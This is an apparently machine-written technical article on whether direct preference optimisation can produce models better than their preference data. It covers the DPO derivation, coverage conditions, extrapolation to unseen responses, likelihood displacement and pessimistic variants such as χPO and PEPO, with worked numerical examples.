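# Whether preference optimisation can exceed the limits of its training preference data

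## How preference optimisation works and what its data could limit

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. The training shifts the model towards responses like the preferred ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of learning from such comparisons. Both methods are part of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant.

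The comparisons are often the only new data in this stage, so they may limit the result. Training on mediocre responses or careless labels could produce a mediocre or unreliable model. Whether it does depends on how training uses each pair and on what "better than the data" means.

### Preference pairs and the reward behind them

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses. The chosen response is the one the labeller marked as better, and the other is the rejected response. The label records only this order, not how much better the chosen response is, why it is better, or whether either response is good.

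To get from orders to numbers, both RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number standing for its quality, and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

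The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

Placing every response on one scale is a strong assumption. It rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. It is also doubtful when a dataset combines many people's labels, since people with different tastes may not share a single reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call the assumption unreasonable in that case but adopt it for most of their analysis, and the field as a whole treats it in roughly the same way.

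### The RLHF objective

A language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called a policy, written π(y | x). RLHF trains it in two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the observed labels come out as high as possible. Then the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is

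J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model before preference training. The coefficient β scales the penalty.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] over responses drawn from the trained policy. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite when the trained policy gives any probability to a response the reference policy could never produce.

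Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different responses may get high scores for bad text. Without the penalty, a policy can also collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

### The derivation of DPO

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For a fixed prompt, J is a sum over all possible responses:

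J = Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Now define a new distribution by taking the reference policy's probabilities, multiplying each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescaling so that they add up to one:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses. Substituting this definition into J and collecting terms gives

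J = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_opt is the best policy. With β at 0.5, if one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e², about 7.4.

This closed form was known before DPO, and on its own it is of little use, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

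r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so the intractable part cancels. What remains is a preference probability written in terms of policies, with no separate reward in it. Putting the policy in training, π, in the place of π_opt and maximising the likelihood of the labels yields the DPO loss for a pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r:

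loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

The expression β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] is the implicit reward. A policy trained this way is also a reward model, because anyone who knows the probabilities that it and the reference policy assign to a response can compute the implicit reward for that response.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the rewriting need not lose generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy, and each family of such functions contains one with the implicit form. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses.

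DPO is much more practical to run than RLHF with PPO, which keeps four models in memory at once, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). DPO keeps two and doesn't have to generate text during training.

### One pair worked through

The probabilities below are invented. They are far larger than those of real responses, which are products of hundreds of token probabilities, but this doesn't matter because the loss depends only on ratios. In this example, β is 0.5 and the reference policy favours the rejected response.

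| Policy | Chosen response | Rejected response | Implicit reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (start of training) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Trained policy A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.549 | 0.456 |
| Trained policy B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.549 | 0.456 |

At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, whatever the two probabilities are. The gradient pushes the log probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, each with weight β × (1 − σ(margin)), which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under policy A, the chosen response is 1.5 times as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one is half as likely, so the margin is 0.5 × (log 1.5 − log 0.5) = 0.549 and the weight drops to 0.18. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore get less weight. Rafailov and colleagues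 found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Policy B has the same loss, although the chosen response has become less likely than before training. The loss depends on the chosen response only relative to the rejected one, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) makes this point about the objective in general. Here the combined probability of the two responses has fallen from 0.30 to 0.15. The other 0.15 has gone to responses that no labeller compared, and this pair does not determine which ones.

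If many labellers see this pair and 80% prefer the chosen response, the loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals 0.8. That requires a margin of log 4, and therefore a sixteenfold shift in the odds between the two responses. The chosen response goes from half as likely as the rejected one to eight times as likely. With β at 0.1, the same labels would require a shift by a factor of about a million. If the data contain the pair only once, with one label, the loss on that pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows.

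The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy made the rejected response fifty times as likely as the chosen one, the sixteenfold shift would still leave the rejected response about three times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat this as a flaw in the reasoning behind DPO. But as they acknowledge, the best policy under the RLHF objective has the same property, because the KL penalty is there to keep the policy close to the reference. So even when a label is correct and training fits it perfectly, the model can still give the worse answer more often.

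### When DPO and RLHF coincide

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. The algebra above is exact, but it supports that conclusion only under two premises, neither of which holds for a real language model.

The derivation maximises J over all distributions, so it assumes that the policy class can express any distribution over responses. π_opt is attainable only if some setting of the network's weights produces it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes this assumption as a tabular policy, one with a separate adjustable entry for every combination of prompt and response. A transformer has billions of weights, but there are far more possible responses a few hundred tokens long, and any change in the weights that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of many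 others. When no setting of the weights expresses the true reward, a situation called misspecification, the outcome depends on which pairs the data include. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same value when both the reward model and the policy can express the true reward, and that either method can do better when one of them cannot.

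Song and colleagues observe that the familiar claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent also requires the implicit reward to match the true reward for every prompt and response, whereas supervised learning can at best achieve a small average error on responses like those in the dataset. That average weights each response by its frequency, so the implicit reward can be badly wrong for a response that the reference policy would produce once in a million draws, while the average error hardly changes. If training raises that response's probability to one in ten, every tenth answer is a mistake that was not apparent from the data. The reward model in RLHF has no better guarantee of accuracy, but the KL penalty in RLHF acts on responses that the policy actually produces, while the DPO loss uses only the two responses in each pair. How much this matters depends on coverage, which is the extent to which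 the data distribution gives probability to the responses that the trained policy would produce.

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, the policy class contains the best policy, and the optimisation is exact. They also argue from information theory that fitting a reward model to the preference pairs can lose information but cannot add any, and that sampling from the policy cannot add any either.

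This limits the information available from the pairs, but it doesn't imply that the trained model can be no better than the responses in them. The formula for π_opt multiplies the reference policy by a factor for the reward, and the pairs need to supply only the reward factor. The model's abilities come from everything it learned earlier. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should learn about common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should draw on the rare high-quality code in its training data when it generates code. For that purpose, the labels need to indicate correctly which responses are better, but the pairs don't need to include a response as good as those the trained model should produce. The information argument also assumes that no labels are added during training. If a judge scores fresh samples, those scores add new information.

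### Where the pairs come from

Responses sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, and responses from other models or from people are off-policy data. The original DPO recipe samples both responses in each pair from the reference policy, so the data are on-policy at the first step and become more off-policy as the model changes.

People often reuse existing datasets. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, with responses by an unidentified large model. They first fine-tuned a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen responses so that the reference policy would at least resemble the source of the data. Online DPO, as *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes it, avoids the mismatch between the model and its data by continually collecting new pairs from the current model instead of using a fixed dataset.

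Current open models use both off-policy and on-policy pairs. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, continues with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and then applies DPO. For the off-policy pairs, 24 other models, with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, answered the prompts and a judge model scored the answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a pair, which produced about 246,000 pairs. For the on-policy pairs, the model in training produced eight or twelve answers to each prompt, and a smaller judge model chose the best and worst.

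The 8-billion-parameter model needed only the on-policy pairs. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on those pairs alone led to short, brittle responses, so the team trained it on the off-policy pairs first. The DPO stage raised the average score on the team's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one.

In 2026 DPO is one training stage among several, and its place in the sequence varies. *Thomson* (2026) puts it before on-policy reinforcement learning, as a way to instil such things as output formats with little compute, because supervised fine-tuning in the same position quickly eroded the model's general abilities. *Olmo 3* (2025) treats DPO as a source of capability beyond what supervised fine-tuning can add, even with responses that no longer help as examples to imitate. In Apertus 1.5 the labeller is itself a model,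 so its errors should differ from those of human labellers, with perhaps fewer caused by fatigue and more that recur consistently.

### Four ways to exceed the data

The claim that a model has exceeded its preference data can mean four different things, each with its own yardstick.

Exceeding the preference data can mean that the model gives high probability to good responses that are absent from the pairs. This is trivial if it refers only to exact wording, since hardly any long response a model generates will match one in the dataset word for word. It matters more when a whole kind of response is missing, such as a method of proof or a way of declining a request. Policy B in the table shows that probability can shift to responses nobody compared, but the harder question is whether those responses are good. Song and colleagues construct a case in which DPO raises the probability of the best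 response, although no pair contains it, because it shares features with responses in the data. They also warn that without such shared structure DPO can mistakenly raise the probability of poor responses.

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) compared models' responses with the chosen responses in a preference dataset. On held-out prompts from the Anthropic dialogues, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses. Simply fine-tuning on those responses did not. This is evidence against the idea that the chosen responses set a simple limit on quality, though they were not a very demanding standard, since each was only the better of two. GPT-4's judgments can also differ from people's. In the same paper's summarisation experiment, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did until the prompt included concision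 as a criterion.

The labeller's accuracy is another possible limit, which a model exceeds if its implicit reward ranks pairs of responses correctly more often than the labeller did. Labellers disagree often enough to suggest there is room for this. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries, two people agreed on only 65% of judgements where both summaries came from strong policies, and on 87% where one policy was clearly worse. (Agreement is not accuracy, since two people can share a mistake or differ in taste.) If labellers pick the better response 80% of the time and their errors are random, then with enough labels, the policy with the lowest loss has an implicit reward that always ranks the better response higher. Systematic errors do not average out. If a labeller consistently mistakes length for quality, minimising the loss fits that mistake as a preference for length.

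Finally, a model might improve on qualities that the comparisons do not express. The loss depends only on differences between two responses, so it carries no direct signal about a quality on which chosen and rejected responses do not differ on average. Any improvement on that quality must come through a correlation with something that does differ, or from outside the pairs. Apertus 1.5 suggests that such correlations can help. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 21.3 points on a measure of agreement with the project's charter, a published statement of principles, although the judges used to build its pairs had scored truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Answers that are good in those respects presumably tend to suit the charter too. The same could not be expected for a quality that conflicts with helpfulness.

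A model can exceed its preference data in one respect and not in another. Suppose a food website trains a model on pairs of wheat pancake recipes, and the labeller marks the clearer recipe in each pair without cooking either. After training, the model's recipes may well be clearer than any the labeller chose, and the clarity may carry over to buckwheat pancakes, which no pair included. But recipes with a tablespoon of salt won as often as recipes with a pinch, so the comparisons did not train the model to change the amount, and it over-salts about as often as the reference policy did. Whether the model seems to have surpassed its data therefore depends on whether the evaluator only reads the recipes or also cooks them.

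## Good responses that never appear in the data

A preference dataset typically contains two responses to each prompt, so it omits almost everything a model could write, including responses better than any the labellers saw. DPO has no direct evidence about the omitted responses, but it can still change their probability. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how well the data cover those responses and on what they have in common with the responses in the data.

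### Three kinds of coverage

A reward error on a rare response matters more as training makes that response more common. Coverage conditions limit this effect by bounding the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), assuming the reference policy generated the data. They differ in which policies must satisfy the bound.

Global coverage applies it to every possible policy:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y

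Some of these policies put all their probability on a single response, so the reference policy must give every response, including nonsense, a probability of at least 1 / C_glo. This is a severe requirement for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token responses. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so C_glo must be at least about 10^47.

Coverage within a KL ball applies the ceiling only to policies near the reference policy:

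π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_ball for every policy π with KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≤ d

A policy with a finite divergence from the reference policy never produces a response that the reference policy cannot, so such responses no longer matter. C_ball is never larger than C_glo, but it can still be large. Even within a divergence of 1, a policy can produce a response 10% of the time, which is 22,000 times as often as the reference policy does.

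Single-policy coverage applies the ceiling to one target policy, usually the best one, π*:

π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y

A common variant replaces the maximum with an average:

C(π*) = average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π*

If the reference policy gives an excellent response 10% of the time and the target policy always gives it, C(π*) is 10. Poor coverage of bad responses does not raise this number, since the target policy never produces them.

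### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues compare DPO and RLHF by assuming that both have learned the rewards equally well. On responses drawn from the reference policy, the average squared error of the learned reward is a small number ε. They then bound how far each trained policy falls short of the best one on the RLHF objective J:

DPO with global coverage: J(π*) − J(π) ≤ constant × C_glo × √ε

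RLHF with coverage in a KL ball: J(π*) − J(π) ≤ constant × C_ball × √ε

The two proofs follow the same steps. The trained policy maximises the learned reward, so it can do worse than π* only if that reward misjudges the difference between a response from π* and one from the trained policy. The assumption bounds the average squared error in these differences by ε, but only for pairs drawn from the reference policy. Switching to pairs with one response from π* and one from the trained policy multiplies that error by at most the square of the coverage constant, one factor for each response. Taking the square root gives a bound of the constant times √ε.

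RLHF and DPO differ in which policies training can return. If the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R / β, so the preference data only need to cover policies within that limit. The bound is realistic because engineers routinely clip or normalise reward-model outputs. DPO's implicit reward is β times a log ratio, and the method does not limit the size of that ratio. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could output unlimited rewards.

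Their proof that DPO needs global coverage uses three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, β is 1, and the two seen responses both have a true reward of 0. The best policy is the reference policy. If the implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both seen responses, each has a probability of 0.5 × e^(−0.1), or 0.452, and the unseen response gets the remaining 9.5%. The average squared error is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite, so J is minus infinity.

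The DPO loss does not reflect these two errors, because they cancel in the reward difference and leave the loss at its minimum. If both rewards were 1 too low, the loss would still be at its minimum and 63% of the probability would be on the unseen response. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, its probabilities for all the responses in the data can be scaled down by a common factor, and the freed probability spread over the other responses in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss. In RLHF the same errors would do no harm, because the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by a reward factor, so a response with zero reference probability still has zero probability.

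The infinite penalty is somewhat artificial, since a language model's output layer never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference probability of the third response were one in a million, the divergence would be about 1. The damage would then depend mostly on how bad the third response is, and the labels contain no information about that. The proof also shows only that a bad policy can fit the labels perfectly, not that training will find it.

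The guarantee for RLHF is not very strong at practical settings either. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the KL ball has a radius of 20. A policy inside it can put all its probability on a response that the reference policy would give twice in a billion draws, so C_ball can approach 500 million. Song and colleagues note this exponential growth and conjecture that it prevents RLHF from succeeding with only single-policy coverage. Both bounds also assume a small reward error, and if the policy cannot express the true reward, even global coverage is not sufficient. So the theorems explain why DPO is more exposed to missing responses, but they don't predict how much worse it will do.

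### How a model can extrapolate correctly

In the counterexample, the probability of the third response could take any value. A neural network is more constrained because the same weights determine the probabilities of all its responses. These shared weights allow DPO to find the unseen best response in the example by Song and colleagues.

Three responses have the feature values [1, 0], [0.5, 0.5] and [0, 1]. The policy has one weight per feature, and the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its weighted feature sum. Both weights start at 1, so each response starts with a probability of one third. Labellers compare only the first two responses. The printed example gives the true reward the weights [10, 1], which would make the unseen third response the worst. Swapping the weights to [1, 10] makes it the best, as the accompanying argument requires, and gives the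 following result at β = 1.

| Response | In the data | True reward | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| Second | Yes | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| Third | No | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

With enough labels, we can estimate that the second response beats the first 98.9% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 4.5. The second response's features lie halfway between those of the first and the third, so a reward that is linear in the features must rise by another 4.5 from the second to the third. The labels therefore determine the third response's reward relative to the other two, even though nobody compared it, and the policy cannot place its probability arbitrarily. The second response correctly loses almost all of its probability, even though labellers nearly always preferred it to the first, because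 the third has a higher reward.

In such a model, coverage depends on whether the data vary along every direction of the feature space. It can be measured by φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ, where φ is a response's feature vector and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. If the two seen responses are equally common, the measure is 2 for each of them and 10 for the unseen one, so the data cover the unseen response, though less well. A ratio of probabilities would be infinite for that response because the data never include it.

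Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The true reward was linear in the features. The 10,000 labelled pairs compared only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Under both DPO and RLHF, the average log probability of the preferred responses fell while that of the unseen best response rose.

They then removed the shared features, so that nothing learned about one response applied to any other. This version had 500 responses with random rewards, and half of them appeared in the preference pairs. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, but this was not an improvement, because the labels contained no information about which unseen responses were good.

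The successful simulation favoured extrapolation because the policy used exactly the features that determined the true reward. The same mechanism can mislead a model that has the wrong features. For example, a model might choose among three pancake recipes, with no salt, half a teaspoon and a full teaspoon. Cooks compare the first two and correctly prefer the one with half a teaspoon. If the model represents the recipes only by the amount of salt, and treats quality as linear in that amount, it will put nearly all its probability on the full teaspoon. More correct labels on the same pair would only make the model more confident.

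### Whether unseen responses keep their probability

Some theoretical work appears to rule out extrapolation of either sort. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state as a theorem that a gradient descent step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a high-reward response that cannot occur in the data. Kim and colleagues make the same claim for any response outside the data. If this were true, DPO could never promote a good response that labellers had not seen.

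In their proof, Pan and colleagues calculate how the loss changes with each response's log ratio, log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], and adjust that log ratio accordingly. An unseen response does not enter the loss, so its log ratio does not change. But this assumes that training can adjust each log ratio independently, which it can't, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one.

The problem shows up even in a model with no shared features, where each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit. A response's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected logits, so a gradient step raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount, and leaves the logits of unseen responses unchanged. But the step usually changes the sum in the denominator,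 which changes the probability of every unseen response.

Suppose the chosen response starts with probability 0.10, the rejected one with 0.20 and all unseen responses together with 0.70. If a training step multiplies the chosen response's unnormalised probability by 1.5 and divides the rejected one's by 1.5, the probabilities after renormalising are 0.153, 0.136 and 0.712, so the unseen responses gain. If the chosen response had started at 0.20 and the rejected one at 0.10, the same step would have reduced the unseen total to 0.656. For small steps, unseen responses gain probability if the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one and lose it otherwise.

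In this model, training never changes the ratio between the probabilities of any two unseen responses. It can move probability into or out of the unseen group, but it cannot make the good responses in that group more likely relative to the bad ones. This matches the failure in the simulation without shared features, although the rise in unseen probability there did not have to happen. With separate logits and a uniform starting policy, plain gradient descent cannot lower the combined weight of the seen responses, so it cannot raise the total probability of the unseen ones. The rise must have depended on the starting policy, the optimiser or the way the simulation represented the policy.

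When responses share weights, even the ratios can change. Kim and colleagues observed this after training a language model for one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Most other responses' probabilities barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. With a larger batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to updates for one response also affecting related ones.

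Both groups' practical advice to put better responses into the data still makes sense despite the flaw in the theorem, because DPO has no direct signal about a response outside the data and relying on spillover is risky. Kim and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with responses from many language models. They trained one model on the original pairs. For a second model, they replaced the chosen responses with the best of several samples from the reference policy, as scored by a reward model. For a third, they sampled from the second model and continued its training.

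The second model beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons, the third beat the second in 52.1%, and the third beat the first in 58.6%. A reward model selected the new responses, so the gains come partly from information that the original labels did not contain.

They also analyse repeated rounds in a simplified setting, where a policy outputs a number with Gaussian noise and the target is a linear function of the prompt. Each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. If every possible number has some probability of appearing in each round's data, the error in the policy's weights after t rounds is β / (β + 2tσ²) of its initial size, where σ² is the initial noise variance. With β and σ² both at 1, a third of the error remains after one round and about a twentieth after ten. This result is more encouraging than the no-change theorem, but it relies on full coverage and on the policy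 having the same linear form as the target, the same conditions that made extrapolation work for Song and colleagues.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training that lowers both the DPO loss and the average log probability of the chosen responses. Both responses in a typical pair become less probable, as with policy B in the worked DPO example. The paper calls the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

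Preference optimisation can make the chosen response less likely. Researchers had attributed this to limited model capacity or to the interaction of many training examples and tokens. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes by training models on a single prompt with single-token responses. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. In three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probability of the chosen token always fell at some point during training, by between 0.21 and 0.96.

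Probability sometimes shifted to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of other tokens, including versions of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probability of "No" and "Never".

Their explanation starts from how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the preceding text into a vector called the hidden embedding, and each token has its own vector, called its unembedding. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two. A gradient step on the DPO loss moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Every other token's logit rises or falls depending on how well its unembedding aligns with that difference.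 If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, most of what their unembeddings share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single feature measures agreement, with scores of +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the difference between their scores, which is +1. This is towards agreement, so "Yes" can gain probability.

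| Token | Agreement score | Start | After a step of 1 | After a step of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Yes (not in the pair) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

At each step, "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the label requires. But the direction from "Never" to "No" continues to "Yes", just as the direction from the first response to the second continued to the third in the three-response example. The unseen response in that example was the best one, whereas "Yes" means the opposite of the chosen response. A falling probability for the chosen response therefore doesn't necessarily mean training has failed, but someone has to check which responses became more likely instead.

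For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how much displacement a pair is likely to cause. They add up the hidden embeddings along the chosen response to get a vector H_c, do the same for the rejected response to get H_r, and compute

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

A high CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) score means that the model represents the two responses in a preference pair in similar ways. To test the measure, models were trained on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses gained probability when the scores were low, and lost more probability the higher the scores were. Two simpler measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses.

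The most serious case came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and the labels favoured refusals. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so the labels often ranked one refusal above another.

On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models had generated their own training responses, so a mismatch between the model and the source of its data could not have initially caused the drop.

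Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after correcting for length, prevented the decline and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the decline but helped less. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers each caused the problem when used alone, which suggests that the problem depends on how clearly the two responses in a pair differ. Razin and colleagues do not regard displacement as a general defect of DPO, and they cite DPO's good results in ordinary instruction following as evidence that the effect is often benign there.

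### Overoptimisation and pessimistic training

Missing responses also help to explain overoptimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while the true quality of the outputs stalls or falls. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* by training several models with DPO for multiple passes over UltraFeedback. After each pass, they compared the trained model with its starting point on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. Every model's win rate rose at first and then fell sharply. The version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one, because that loss measures how well a model ranks given responses and is a poor guide to the quality of the ones it now writes.

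Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether the preference pairs contain too little information for any algorithm to avoid the problem, or whether DPO uses them badly. They argue that the algorithm is at least partly at fault, and that a better one should be pessimistic, meaning that it should assume a low reward for a response when the data leave its reward uncertain.

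Their method, χPO, builds the pessimism into the penalty for leaving the reference policy. It relies on an inequality that holds for any policy π:

average reward error under π ≤ √( C(π) × average squared error under π_ref )

C(π), the averaged single-policy coverage constant, equals the χ² divergence from the reference policy up to a constant factor and shift. Penalising the χ² divergence therefore penalises the quantity that can magnify reward errors. KL divergence is a poor substitute because it can be small even when C(π) is large. In the earlier counterexample with a one-in-a-million response, the trained policy's KL divergence is about 1, but its C(π) is about 9,000.

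χPO is a one-line change to DPO. Let z be the ratio of a response's trained probability to its reference probability. DPO uses β log z as the implicit reward, while χPO uses β(z + log z) and also clips the difference between the two rewards in a pair. With β at 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 requires a ratio of about 22,000 in DPO and about 8 in χPO. For the same reward, χPO therefore shifts the policy much less toward responses that the data hardly cover.

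Huang and colleagues prove that, with n preference pairs, the average reward of the χPO policy falls short of that of any comparison policy π* by at most

constant × √( C(π*) × log( |Π| / δ ) / n )

Here |Π| is the number of policies the model can express and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which the paper describes as a feature of the Bradley–Terry model. DPO's corresponding bound depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy in the class, even if they cover the comparison policy well.

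In this precise sense, a trained model can give better responses than are typical of its data. If one in ten of the reference policy's responses is excellent, C(π*) is 10, and learning to give an excellent response every time takes roughly ten times as many pairs as the bound requires for matching the reference policy. If an excellent response appears once in a million draws, the factor is a million.

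The guarantee holds only if the reference policy generated the pairs, the model can express the best policy under the new penalty, and the implicit rewards stay within a known range. The best choice of β depends on C(π*), which nobody knows beforehand, and without that knowledge the bound grows in proportion to C(π*) rather than its square root. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a supervised loss to DPO, the remedy that prevented the decline in refusals, does not give a comparable guarantee for general policy classes.

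The condition about who generated the pairs often fails. UltraFeedback contains responses from GPT-4, and people training a small open model cannot look up the probabilities GPT-4 gave them. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, doesn't need those probabilities. It splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a DPO-like policy on each, using small sets of additional weights on top of a shared model. A shift in each policy's loss makes its reward estimates slightly more conservative. To combine the policies, PEPO puts their probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

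Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Ignoring the correction, the minimums are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.01, which become about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01 when rescaled to sum to 1. The third response, for which the two policies' probabilities differ most, nearly disappears. Nobody can compute these minimums for all possible texts, but PEPO can draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability that depends on the probabilities the others give it. A faster version combines the policies token by token.

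Barla and colleagues compared the faster version of PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised loss. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model after the number of passes that worked best for that method. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
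| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 69.7% | 72.4% |

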